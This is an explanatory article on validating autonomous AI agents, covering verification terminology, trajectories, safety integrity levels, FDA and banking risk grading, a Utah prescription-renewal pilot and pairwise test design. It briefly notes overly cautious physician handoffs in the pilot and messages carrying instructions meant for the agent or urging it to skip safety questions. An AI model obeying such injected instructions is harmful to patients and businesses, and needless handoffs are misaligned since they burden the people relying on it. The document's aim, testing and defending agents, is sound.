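# Validating Autonomous AI Agents Across Application Domains

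## What it means to validate an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing actions, using tools such as a database or a payment service, and reacting to what happens. Validating an agent means showing, with evidence, that its behaviour is acceptable for a stated use. Validation practices differ widely between fields of use, or domains, such as aviation, drug development and retail service, each with its own tasks, harms, rules and experts. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found formal frameworks in safety-critical domains, such as the ISO PAS 8800 standardisation effort for cars. In enterprise services, the practice was still taking shape, and one interviewee in financial analytics treated AI "as a junior developer" and checked its output with several models.

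These differences matter more when a system is used in more than one domain. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the example of an AI model that both screens job applicants and drafts emails, where only the screening may warrant an independent evaluation. When a system moves from one such use to another, its owner will want to know how much of the first validation still holds.

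### Verification, validation, evaluation and assurance

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The written specification tells the agent to refund unopened goods within 30 days of delivery and to refuse opened ones. Testers send it a thousand recorded requests, and it applies the rule every time. The agent passes verification, which checks that a system meets its written specification. Then a customer reports that her kettle arrived cracked. She had to open the box to find out, so the agent refuses the refund, as specified. The agent followed its specification but fails validation, because the shop had always meant to refund faulty goods.

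*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, defines verification as checking whether the builder built the system right, and validation as checking whether the builder built the right system. ISO 9000, an older quality standard that NIST, the US standards institute, quotes in its AI risk framework, ties validation to "a specific intended use or application", so nobody can validate an agent in general. According to NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), a validator has to know the use case, the context and the needs of the organisation that will run the system, while a verifier can work from the specification.

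NIST uses "evaluation" for any documented finding on whether, or how far, a system meets set criteria, so verification and validation are both evaluations with particular goals. Testing is evaluation by a strictly specified, repeatable procedure. Scoring the shop's agent on the thousand recorded requests is a test, while interviewing customers the agent turned away is an evaluation but not a test. The Singapore glossary defines assurance as the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended, which requires sound specification, design and implementation as well as verification and validation. The glossary also notes that other authors define these terms differently.

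Engineers often arrange design and testing as a "V", with a stage of testing for each stage of design. *VReAct* (2026) describes unit tests as checking the detailed design, integration tests the architecture, and acceptance tests the requirements. The paper bases its proposal on the observation that an agent's control loop is also a delivery process of this kind, but runs at high speed during use and lacks the certification steps.

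### The trajectory

*Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) describes that loop as four repeated steps in which the agent observes its environment, reasons about what to do, acts, and updates its memory. Errors can accumulate from one round to the next, and some actions are irreversible. Checking only the final answer would miss much of this, so validators need to examine the whole run.

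Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, a mapping study that sorts 262 papers on the subject, give the run a formal definition. A trajectory is a finite sequence in order of time:

$$\tau = (x_0, x_1, \dots, x_T), \qquad x_t = (s_t, a_t, m_t), \qquad s_t \in \mathcal{S},\; a_t \in \mathcal{A},\; m_t \in \mathcal{M}$$

Each step $x_t$ is a triple of a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ and a set of notes $m_t$. The state is the relevant condition of the agent and its surroundings at step $t$, and the action is what the agent selects in that state. The notes record details of the step, such as which tool the agent called, when, and on what evidence. The sets $\mathcal{S}$, $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{M}$ contain all possible states, actions and notes. Step numbers start at zero, so a run whose last step is $T$ has $T+1$ triples.

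Suppose the shop has corrected its rule, and the customer with the cracked kettle writes again. The state $s_0$ contains her message and an order number. In action $a_0$ the agent looks up the order, and $m_0$ records the name of the database and the time. The state $s_1$ also includes the kettle's price, 40 dollars, and the fact that it arrived twelve days ago. In $a_1$ the agent fetches the refund policy, and $m_1$ records which version it fetched. The state $s_2$ includes the rule on faulty goods. In $a_2$ the agent instructs the payment service to return 40 dollars, and $m_2$ records the transaction number. In $s_3$ the payment has gone through. In $a_3$ the agent sends the customer a message that ends the run, and $m_3$ records that no member of staff took part. The run has four triples, so $T = 3$.

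A second run could end with the same polite message after the agent had paid twice, and a third after it had paid before reading the policy and happened to be right. A test of only the final message would pass all three runs. Mirto and colleagues note that any intermediate step with outside effects can leave the environment in an inconsistent state even when the final answer looks correct. Their definition doesn't require a complete record. The state may be only partly visible (the agent may not know that the customer has also complained to her bank), and the notes need only let someone reconstruct why a step occurred and what effects it had outside the agent.

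### Five mismatches with component testing

Software engineers traditionally build confidence in a system by testing its parts, then the connections between them, then the whole. Mirto and colleagues list five assumptions behind component-focused testing that hold less well for agents.

Determinacy is the assumption that repeating a test gives the same or a predictably equivalent result. An agent's model produces its output partly by chance, and a tool that works in one run may be unavailable in the next, so the same starting state can lead to different trajectories. The study gives the example of a support agent that chooses different refund procedures for equivalent complaints. A single good run is therefore weak evidence of how the agent will behave, and testers have to decide how much variation they will accept.

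Testers also rely on decomposition, in which evidence about components, together with a limited set of integration tests, supports a claim about the whole system. This can fail in software that extracts findings from clinical documents, grades their urgency and drafts a note. An extraction error carries over undetected into the later stages, even if grading and drafting would each pass their own tests. NIST describes a related difficulty, which is that a model's behaviour is so hard to predict that engineers struggle to reason about its effect on the software built on it.

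The specification mismatch concerns requirements, such as "escalate appropriately", that nobody can write as a complete list of inputs and correct outputs. In a Utah pilot, an agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions and passes some cases to a physician. It passed on 28% of cases, and the physicians found 31% of those handoffs overly cautious, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state's AI office welcomed the caution in a new system but expects to want less of it later, so the correct output depends on a policy that changes.

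Engineers can keep the environment constant in a test laboratory by using fixed data and stand-ins for outside services, but an agent in use depends on live data, other people's software and human responses. Mirto and colleagues point to industrial models that perform well on historical data and then degrade when sensors shift, equipment wears or the plant changes its mode of operation. Errors in such a model then affect the actions of any agent that relies on it.

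Finally, component testing relies on the assumption that a team can establish correctness before release. The study's counterexample is a rehabilitation-planning agent that becomes less reliable after the codes for therapy slots change. Such an agent could still pass all its release tests. For the same reason, NIST regards evaluation results as tied to the time of the evaluation.

The list of five assumptions is a synthesis, not a measurement, and the study concedes that experienced testers never held them in so simple a form. Testers of distributed software dealt with nondeterminism long before language models, and engineers of cyber-physical systems (software coupled to physical processes, as in vehicles or power plants) have long tested against a changing environment. Trajectory-level evidence from agents in real use is still scarce. The study makes a narrower claim about agents that is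 more convincing. Their range of actions is so open that nobody can list all the acceptable trajectories. Their instructions and tool descriptions work as contracts, but are written in ordinary language that can change without notice. Their memory makes their current behaviour depend on their earlier behaviour.

### What remains of classical testing

The older methods remain useful within tighter limits. In the shop, a unit test suits the function that counts the days since delivery, because the same dates always give the same number. A contract test can confirm that the payment service still accepts and returns the fields the agent expects. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis, which lists the ways a part can fail and the effects of each failure, works well on a single tool call such as the payment. So does fault injection, in which an engineer deliberately makes the order database return an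 outdated record and watches what the agent does next. Change control, which means recording and approving every new version, extends to the model and its tool descriptions. ISO/IEC (2025) guidance on applying formal methods, simulation and evaluation to AI systems likewise treats these analyses as a complement to traditional testing. Mirto and colleagues argue that the older methods do not establish that sound components will produce an acceptable trajectory.

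### The parts of a validation architecture

A validation architecture is the whole arrangement that supplies this step. Its parts come into use in roughly the following order.

1. Scope: the validator writes down the permitted use, the operating conditions (the limits within which the claim holds) and the integrity level, a grade that fixes how much evidence a function needs, given the harm its failure could cause.
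2. Test environment: engineers build a setting in which the agent can act without consequences, e.g. a copy of the order database with simulated customers, and choose scenarios for it. They also fix the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, memory and limits during a run.
3. Oracle: a program, a rule, a model or a person decides if each run was acceptable.
4. Statistics: the validator works out how many runs the claim needs. One common measure is pass^k, the probability that the agent succeeds in all of k repeated runs of the same task.
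5. Runtime monitor: a component checks the agent's behaviour during operation and can warn, block or stop it.
6. Assurance case: a structured argument links the claim to the evidence, so that a reviewer can attack it.
7. Revalidation: after a change in the agent or its setting, the team repeats some or all of the work.

A mistake near the top of the list undermines everything below it. NIST gives the example of an organisation that wants to assess a system's security but defines the task as assessing the model's security. Its findings leave out the infrastructure, however careful its tests are.

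### From the shop to the clinic

Suppose a clinic now proposes using the shop's agent for prescription renewals. The clinic, like the shop, is hypothetical, but the Utah pilot is a real counterpart. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, from Becker's Hospital Review, describes a process in which patients confirm that they are in the state. The system then reviews their prescription history, asks clinical questions, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers an uncertain case to a physician. The clinic's proposal is easy to understand because the shop's job and the clinic's both begin with a request and a record, apply rules, and end in an action or a handoff to a person.

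| | Refunds in the shop (invented) | Renewals at the clinic (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Order database, refund policy, payment service, messages to the customer, handoff to staff | Patient record, list of renewable drugs, drug-interaction database, orders to the pharmacy, messages to the patient, handoff to a physician |
| Rules | Refund faulty or unopened goods within 30 days of delivery; never pay twice for one item; pass refunds above 200 dollars to staff | Renew only what a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days; no controlled substances, new prescriptions or changes of treatment; pass doubtful cases to a physician |
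| Worst failures | Mass payments to fraudsters; refusal of money that the shop owes | Renewal of a drug that is harming the patient; supply to a patient who deceives the agent because of an addiction |

The clinic's rules on drugs and durations follow those that TechTarget reports for Utah. Its worst failures are also based on concerns from the debate there. Semafor's *Utah becomes first US state to test AI prescriptions* (2026) reported fears that patients with addictions could manipulate the system and that it could miss warning signs. In Straight Arrow News's *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who comes for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, so that a clinician has to judge whether the drug is the cause.

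This example shows that much of the similarity is in the wording. The shop can usually decide a refund from its records, because a delivery date needs no interpretation. But the Utah medical licensing board, which asked the state to suspend the pilot, objected that renewing a prescription involves reassessing the patient, including checking for side effects and new drug interactions. The shop can try to recover a mistaken payment, while a clinic may be unable to reverse an injury. Prescriptions are also subject to a legal restriction that refunds are not. The Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, and that Utah officials had to waive those requirements.

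### Method, tools and evidence

A validation can transfer from the shop to the clinic in three ways, and people who say that it "carries over" often don't specify which they mean. The clinic could reuse the shop's method of setting limits, simulating cases, repeating runs and monitoring the result. It could reuse the tools, such as the simulator, the harness and the program that grades the runs. Or it could rely on the evidence, meaning the agent's results in the shop.

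The case for a common method is fairly strong. Al-Refai and colleagues compared power systems, autonomous vehicles and robots, high-performance computing, and communication networks, and concluded that trustworthiness is the same problem in each field, described in different terms. They propose a reusable framework modeled on the graded certification used in aviation and carmaking. But all four are engineering fields with hard constraints, so the conclusion applies to a clinic or a shop only by analogy.

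Even a fully general method needs tools suited to each domain. NIST's draft *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) sets out four stages for assessing any AI system, which produce an assessment with events and tools that fit one organisation's objectives. The method can serve many domains because it leaves the choice of events and tools open. Simulated customers with cracked kettles are useless for testing an agent in a clinic, and a grader that compares refund amounts cannot determine whether a rash is a side effect. The software that records each trajectory could probably be reused with few changes, but it would still have to record new runs in the clinic because the existing ones are about refunds.

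Evidence carries over least from one domain to another. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that a finding should not transfer automatically to a different workflow, user population, jurisdiction or consequential use. Moving from the shop to the clinic changes all of these except perhaps the jurisdiction. The word "automatically" leaves room for well-argued exceptions. For example, if the clinic kept the shop's login component unchanged, test results for that component might well remain informative, even though the clinic would have no use for the shop's refund grader.

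Doctronic's figures show how easily readers can mistake evidence about one use of an agent for evidence about another. The company told Utah's regulators of a 99.2% match on 500 urgent-care cases, according to Becker's Hospital Review, but the Utah pilot covers prescription renewals. In the pilot's first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the agent recommended, though Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's physicians. The difference between the two percentages doesn't measure the effect of changing the use, because the cases and the questions differed. The state required separate evidence on renewals by having physicians review the agent's first ones, 250 in each class of medication by Becker's account. *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with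 Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, instead describes the requirement as 250 patients in real time and another 1,000 in retrospect.

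## Defining the permitted use and the evidence it requires

Doctronic's urgent-care figure supports a claim about urgent care but leaves open how well the agent handles prescription renewals. Readers can tell this only if someone has written down what the agent may do, for whom, and under whose supervision. This description limits the claim and lets a validator estimate how much harm a mistake could cause. Many regulated fields use that estimate to decide how much evidence a developer must produce.

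### Limits in driving, medicine and software

Carmakers limit their claims to an operational design domain. SAE J3016, the standard behind the industry's levels of driving automation, defines this as the conditions a driving system is designed to operate in, including weather, geography, time of day and whether certain traffic or road features are present. A robotaxi's domain might be mapped city streets with a speed limit below 60 kilometres an hour, in any weather except snow. Its developer can't then claim anything about motorways, so it needs no evidence about them.

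A car can leave its domain mid-journey, for example when snow starts falling, so the developer also has to plan for that. At level 3 of SAE's scale, a driver must take over when the system requests it. At level 4, the system has to reach a safe state on its own, for example by pulling over. As Al-Refai and colleagues note, the car safety standard ISO 21448 emphasises defining the domain, detecting when the system has left it, and triggering a safe fallback.

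ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a component failing, such as when a braking system mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper by specialists from the aerospace, rail and car industries, explains how the standard divides driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developer knows of them. Scenarios that are unsafe and unknown are the hardest to deal with, because nobody can write a test for them in advance. The developer reduces them over repeated rounds of work "as much as possible with an acceptable level of effort". A narrow operational design domain makes this easier, since each excluded condition removes some unknown scenarios along with the known ones.

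Medical regulators start from intended use, the manufacturer's account of what a device is for. For AI models that produce data for decisions about drugs, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a narrower term, context of use. Its 2025 draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, defines this as the specific role and scope of a model in addressing a stated question.

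The draft illustrates this with a hypothetical Drug A, which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. For a new trial, the company wants a model to predict each participant's risk from lab values and other baseline characteristics, so that people at low risk can go home. The model's role is to sort participants into low-risk and high-risk groups, and its scope is to serve as the only evidence for the decision. If a physician's examination also informed the decision, the context of use would change even though the software and patients stayed the same. An operational design domain would not capture this change, because it describes the conditions around the car and not the other evidence behind a decision.

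FDA applies the same idea to laboratory methods that can replace animal tests. National Law Review's *Beyond Animal Testing* (2026) reports that FDA's database of past uses comes with a caution that a method's appearance in one review is not general approval.

Software agents have no equally settled term. Their owners can limit them through tool permissions and written policies. A tool permission is an access right enforced outside the model. For example, the shop can configure its payment service to reject any refund above 200 dollars that comes from the agent, whatever the model produces. A written policy is an instruction in ordinary language, such as the rule to refund faulty goods. It works only as far as the model interprets and follows it, and a customer can try to talk the agent out of it. Permissions are cruder, however, because a payment service can compare amounts but cannot determine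 whether a kettle arrived cracked. A validator can check permissions with classical tests on fixed inputs, but needs recorded trajectories to assess how well the agent follows the policy.

### What an agent's operating conditions must add

An agent's operating conditions need to cover its tools, data sources, authority to act, the reversibility of its actions, and handover to a person, as well as its surroundings. A car's operational design domain can leave out the car's actions and describe its surroundings, because those actions are few, mainly steering, braking and accelerating, and are the same in every domain. An agent chooses among tools, so two agents in identical surroundings can be able to do very different things.

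The statement should name each tool, its version and the operations the agent may perform with it. In the shop, the agent may read the order database but not alter it. If the shop later adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, the refund rules stay the same, but a fraudster can now ask the agent to send a replacement kettle to a different address, which the earlier tests did not cover.

The validator records where the information in each data source comes from, how old it may be, and who can write to it. If the warehouse enters deliveries two days late, an agent that applies the 30-day rule correctly will still grant refunds up to day 32. Customers' messages need special care because outsiders write them and can include false statements or instructions meant for the agent. At the clinic, a prescription history may lack a drug that the patient bought elsewhere.

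Authority to act covers the decisions the agent may make alone. A limit on each decision does not limit the total. With a ceiling of 200 dollars per refund, a fraudster with 500 accounts could still collect 100,000 dollars. The shop can prevent this by also capping the agent's total refunds at, say, 20,000 dollars a day.

Some actions allow correction for a limited time, and the statement should record how long. The clinic can cancel an order at the pharmacy until the patient collects the drug. If the agent holds every order for two hours, a physician has that long to catch a mistake before it reaches anyone. Without that delay, an order is practically irreversible for a patient who lives next to the pharmacy and can collect the drug right away.

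The handover conditions name the cases the agent must pass on, the person who receives them, how long that person has to respond, and what the agent does in the meantime. The person may fail to act, as drivers can when they come to depend on the automation they supervise. Waiting is also safer in some applications than in others. A train can stop when a fault appears, but an aircraft has to stay in the air until it can land. Similarly, the shop's agent can leave a refund until Monday, but the clinic's agent may be dealing with a patient who has taken her last tablet, so the clinic needs a physician on call.

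A limit is useful only if a program or a person can detect that the agent has reached it. Side effects are hard for a program to recognise, so the clinic could have the agent hand over every patient who mentions a new symptom. This condition is easier to check, but it is broader and would lead to more unnecessary handovers, like those that physicians in the Utah pilot found overly cautious.

### Integrity levels for machines, cars and aircraft

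With the limits in writing, the validator can grade the function by the harm its failure could cause. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four grades called safety integrity levels, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. For a safety function that works continuously or very often, level $n$ corresponds to a band for the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour, abbreviated PFH:

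$$10^{-(n+5)} \le \text{PFH} < 10^{-(n+4)}, \qquad n = 1, 2, 3, 4$$

A SIL 3 function must average less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours of operation, or about 1,140 years. Engineers calculate these rates for random hardware failures, such as a worn-out relay. Software doesn't wear out, so the standard instead recommends development and testing techniques that become more demanding at higher levels.

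ISO 26262, the corresponding standard for road vehicles, has automotive safety integrity levels, or ASILs, from A to D. Engineers rate a hazard for the severity of the injuries (S1 to S3), for exposure, meaning how often the car is in a situation where the failure would matter (E1 to E4), and for controllability, meaning how hard it is for the people involved to avoid the harm (C1 to C3). The standard gives the result in a lookup table, which simple addition reproduces:

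$$S + E + C = \begin{cases} 10 & \text{ASIL D} \\ 9 & \text{ASIL C} \\ 8 & \text{ASIL B} \\ 7 & \text{ASIL A} \\ \le 6 & \text{ordinary quality management} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a fault could make a car brake fully at motorway speed, and engineers rate it S3, E4 and C3. The sum is 10, which means ASIL D. If a redesign lets almost any driver easily override the braking, the controllability rating falls to C1, the sum to 8, and the level to ASIL B. A crash would cause equally severe injuries, but the driver could now prevent it.

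Before aviation engineers settle a system's design, they grade the aircraft's functions by how severe it would be to lose them. Delseny and colleagues describe a scale from no safety effect to catastrophic, from which engineers derive an assurance level from E up to A. Protective features of the architecture, such as redundancy, can also affect the level. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, then sets the evidence required at each level, with 26 objectives for level D, 62 for C, 69 for B, 71 for A and none for E. Tests must also run every statement in the program from level C upward, take every decision in the code both ways from level B upward, and show at level A that each condition within a decision can independently change its outcome.

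Testers learn little about a language model from these measures of coverage. The program that runs the model contains no branch for cracked kettles, so testers could run every statement without learning how the agent treats them. According to Delseny and colleagues, the difficulty arises because a machine-learning component's behaviour is determined by data instead of the instructions that determine how classical software behaves. They say it is widely accepted that the existing standards may not fully apply to such systems, and that a system could comply without meeting the intent of certification. An agent's owner can therefore use aviation's grading by severity, but will need to replace much of the evidence attached to the grades.

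ISO 21448 includes another way to set the amount of evidence that doesn't depend on the structure of the code. In its example of automatic emergency braking, the developer uses field data to estimate how probable a rear-end collision is without the system. The hazardous event has to be less probable than that, and the developer can use this requirement to calculate how many kilometres of driving data to collect.

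### Why SIL and ASIL do not match

Makers of industrial machines who want to use certified car electronics need to know which safety integrity level (SIL) corresponds to a given automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), but no official conversion exists. In *Towards a Cross-domain Software Safety Assurance Process for Embedded Systems*, Zeller, Höfig and Rothfelder (2021) drew on standards from seven fields, including aviation, rail, nuclear power and health care. They found that all seven use graded levels, each combining the severity of a failure with some notion of its probability. But the fields define severity and probability differently, so they differ in how much risk they accept. Aviation, nuclear, rail and space engineers first assign a level to a function of the system, while car engineers first assign it to a safety goal.

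A SIL corresponds to a numerical failure rate, while an ASIL results from a qualitative judgement about injuries, situations and drivers. But ISO 26262 sets hardware targets for its higher levels, and engineers have used these to map ASILs approximately to SILs. One target is diagnostic coverage, the share of dangerous failures that the system itself detects. The other is a maximum failure rate in FIT, or failures per billion hours (100 FIT equals $10^{-7}$ per hour).

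| ASIL | Minimum diagnostic coverage | Maximum failure rate | SIL by coverage | SIL by failure rate | A cautious mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None set | None set | Undetermined | Undetermined | Below SIL 1 |
| B | 90% | 100 FIT | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 |
| C | 97% | 100 FIT | Between SIL 2 and SIL 3 | SIL 3 | SIL 2 |
| D | 99% | 10 FIT | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 |

The two targets give different answers for the same part. Mapping by failure rate assumes that 100 FIT means the same thing in both standards, but the automotive figure includes some faults that a safety mechanism detects or corrects, and the industrial figure does not. The automotive 100 FIT therefore contains fewer undetected dangerous failures, so treating the figures as equal is conservative. Matching ASIL D to SIL 4 is a more serious problem, because SIL 4 requires redundancy so that the function survives a fault,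 while ISO 26262 was written for cars that have a single engine and can usually pull over.

The cautious mapping in the last column avoids this by placing ASIL D at SIL 3 and the other levels lower. But it covers only hardware and assumes that the new user will separately check the system's architecture and its protection against design faults. The mapping doesn't help with an agent, whose typical errors are neither random hardware failures nor design faults that an engineer can find by reading the code. A developer therefore cannot justify calling an agent "equivalent to SIL 2" on the grounds that a similar one passed as ASIL C.

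### The FDA's credibility framework

Under FDA's draft guidance, a developer assesses a model for one use at a time. The developer defines the question of interest and the context of use, assesses the model risk, writes a plan for establishing the model's credibility, carries it out, documents the results and any deviations from the plan, and decides whether the model is adequate for that use. The early steps come from another field's standard, ASME V&V40, which covers physics-based engineering models of medical devices.

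In the draft, model risk is the possibility that a model's output leads to a wrong decision that causes harm. The developer rates its two factors separately. Model influence is the weight of the model's evidence relative to the other evidence on the question. Decision consequence is the significance of the harm a wrong decision could cause, based on the harm's severity and probability. In the trial of Drug A, the model alone determines who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant sent home by mistake could have a life-threatening reaction far from treatment, so the consequence is also high, and FDA rates the model risk as high.

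In a second invented example, Drug B comes in vials, and a camera system with an AI model checks the volume in every one. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the decision consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from each batch, independently of the model, which makes the model's influence low and its risk medium. The independent check lowers the risk only by reducing the model's influence, because FDA defines decision consequence without regard to how anyone uses a model.

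The grade determines how much the developer has to show. FDA may request minimal information for some low-risk models, but a full description of the inputs, architecture, parameters, training data and evaluation for high-risk ones. It also expects stricter criteria for acceptable performance from high-risk models. The data must be accurate, complete, traceable and relevant to the use, and must include enough representative participants. FDA encourages developers to discuss the grade and the plan with it early.

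The agency doesn't appear to have finalised the framework. At the end of June 2026, FDA's overview *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* still listed the January 2025 version among its selected guidance. In July, Bilodeau (2026) reported that high-level turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain (*The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators agree on common rules, has completed M15, a closely related guideline on the use of models in drug development. EMA's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) records that the EU's medicines committee adopted it in January 2026. According to RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, M15 also bases the assessment of evidence on the question of interest, context of use, model influence and consequences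 of a wrong decision. *Artificial Intelligence In Life Sciences* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes M15 as expressly covering AI models.

Both documents concern models that supply evidence for a decision, whereas an agent may make the decision and carry it out. FDA addressed this difference in an August 2026 discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the proposed scheme grades a function by the consequences of relying on a wrong output and by how strongly it directs the user towards an action, with autonomous action as the extreme case. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) adds that functions for patients may need stronger controls than those for clinicians, because patients are less able to recognise an error. The clinic's renewal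 agent would rank high on all of these criteria. But the paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target*. It poses 26 questions, some about agentic systems, and FDA (2026) is accepting comments until 19 October.

### How banks grade models

US banks have a longer tradition of grading models. From 2011 they followed a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* replaced in April 2026. The revised guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued jointly with two other banking agencies, centers on materiality, which depends on a model's exposure and purpose. Exposure is the significance of the model's output for the bank's business decisions, and a bank can measure it in numbers, such as the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Purpose is qualitative, and models that help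 meet regulatory requirements or manage financial risk generally rank higher.

For an immaterial model, the bank may need to do little more than identify it, monitor its performance and watch for conditions that would make it material. A more material model requires more rigorous testing, validation and oversight. The bank also considers the model's inherent risk, which grows with the model's complexity and number of assumptions. Even an accurate model can carry high risk if the bank misapplies it. When a bank extends a model beyond its original application, the guidance recommends considering further analysis of the new use and its limitations, and a review of the existing controls.

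The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank that deploys an agent still has to choose suitable controls, but it has no official scale for choosing them. KPMG (2026) reports that the agencies plan to issue a request for information on AI models, including agents.

### Grading the same agent in the shop and the clinic

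FDA's draft and the banking guidance can both show what changes when the agent moves from the shop to the clinic, although neither document formally applies in either setting. Suppose the shop's agent handles 10,000 refunds a month, averaging 40 dollars each, and the clinic's agent would handle 300 renewals a month for a fee of 10 dollars each.

On FDA's scale, the shop's agent has high influence because nobody else reviews refunds below 200 dollars. The consequence of a wrong decision is low because a single mistake costs at most 200 dollars. The payment service also stops all the agent's refunds at 20,000 dollars a day, compared with a usual daily total of about 13,300. FDA's draft has no worked example that combines high influence with low consequence, but model risk rises with either factor, so medium is a natural reading. At the clinic, the same software has equally high influence and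 a wrong decision could injure a patient, so the model risk is high.

The clinic could lower the grade by having a physician approve every renewal, as the manufacturer of Drug B did by measuring a sample of vials. This works only if the physician's check is independent. A physician who reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve" 60 times an hour relies on the same information as the agent and may add little to the decision. To claim that the agent has low influence, the clinic would also need evidence about the physicians. For example, it could plant wrong recommendations among real ones and count how many the physicians catch.

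| | Refunds in the shop | Renewals that a physician approves | Renewals without approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model influence | High | Low, if the check is independent | High |
| Decision consequence | Low, with the daily ceiling | High | High |
| Model risk on FDA's scale | Medium | Medium | High |
| Exposure on the banks' scale | 400,000 dollars a month | 3,000 dollars a month | 3,000 dollars a month |
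| Evidence that would fit the grade (invented) | Trajectories on past refund requests; tests of both ceilings; a monthly audit of sampled refunds | Trajectories on cases from the clinic's own patients; the trial with planted errors; tests of the drug list | Trajectories for each class of drug, including rare side effects and deceptive patients; independent review by physicians; a strict limit on harmful renewals; a full account of the model and its data |

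The shop and the supervised clinic both receive a medium grade, but they would need different evidence. The grade indicates roughly how demanding the validation should be, and the context of use determines what the validators examine.

The banking scale gives a different order. By exposure, the shop's agent is more than a hundred times as important as the clinic's, and someone reading the guidance literally might let the clinic do little more than list its agent and monitor it. The clinic's agent ranks higher on purpose, since prescribing is a regulated activity, but the guidance has no formula for weighing purpose against exposure. The mismatch arises mainly because the guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a patient's injury counts only to the extent that it costs the organisation money. The clinic could combine a measured quantity with a judgement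 about purpose, as banks do, but it would have to measure possible injuries instead of dollars.

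## Building test environments and scenarios

Before the clinic lets its agent renew prescriptions without a physician's approval, it needs trajectories for situations that may occur only once a year. It can't wait for those situations to arise or try out an untested agent on patients. Testers therefore write scenarios that each give the agent a task under defined conditions, and run them in a test environment where a wrong order can't reach a patient.

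### From operating conditions to factors

The testers first turn each operating condition into a factor with a few possible values. The patient's record may be complete, lack a drug she bought elsewhere, or still list one she has stopped taking. She may make a plain request, mention a new rash, or urge the agent to skip its safety questions. The drug-interaction database may return current entries, return outdated ones, or time out. The physician on call may reply in ten minutes, in five hours, or not at all. These four factors with three values each give $3^4 = 81$ combinations.

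*M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out, for systems that answer questions about images, that what a test suite guarantees depends on how testers divide the factors. Suppose the clinic's testers write nine versions of the message (three contents in three tones) and nine versions of the record (three defects at three ages). If they treat message and record as two factors, covering every pair of values takes $9 \times 9 = 81$ tests. If they treat content, tone, defect and age as four factors, it takes only nine. Both suites cover "all pairs", but the smaller one omits most of the 81 combinations of message and record.

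### Combining the factors

A covering array of strength $t$ is a set of tests in which every combination of values from any $t$ factors occurs at least once. Testers call the case $t = 2$ pairwise coverage. For $k$ factors with $v$ values each, the number of pairs to cover is

$$\binom{k}{2} v^2 = \binom{4}{2} \times 3^2 = 54$$

Each test of the clinic's agent covers six pairs, so a complete suite needs at least nine tests. These nine are enough:

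| Test | Patient's record | Message | Interaction database | Physician replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complete | Plain request | Answers | In ten minutes |
| 2 | Complete | New rash | Times out | Not at all |
| 3 | Complete | "Skip the questions" | Outdated | In five hours |
| 4 | Lacks a drug | Plain request | Times out | In five hours |
| 5 | Lacks a drug | New rash | Outdated | In ten minutes |
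| 6 | Lacks a drug | "Skip the questions" | Answers | Not at all |
| 7 | Lists a stopped drug | Plain request | Outdated | Not at all |
| 8 | Lists a stopped drug | New rash | Answers | In five hours |
| 9 | Lists a stopped drug | "Skip the questions" | Times out | In ten minutes |

Few real systems are this regular, so testers usually generate the array with a program such as ACTS or PICT (both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, 2026). In 100 randomly generated configurations, *SeqTG* (2026) found that two standard generators used about 40% of their tests to cover the final 10% of pairs.

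Pairwise coverage can also miss a failure that needs three conditions. Suppose the agent renews a harmful drug only when the record lacks a drug, the patient mentions a rash and the database times out. Tests 2, 4 and 5 each contain two of these conditions, but no test contains all three. The suite covers 36 of the 108 three-way combinations, and covering all 108 would take 27 tests.

In a web server that Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) describe, roughly 40% of failures each depended on a single value, another 30% on two values together, and almost 90% in total on three or fewer. In several studies, testing all four-way to six-way combinations found every fault that exhaustive testing found, so NIST calls this approach "effectively exhaustive", within reason. Agents may not show the same distribution as conventional software, because their failures can depend on the wording of a message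 as well as on a few listed values.

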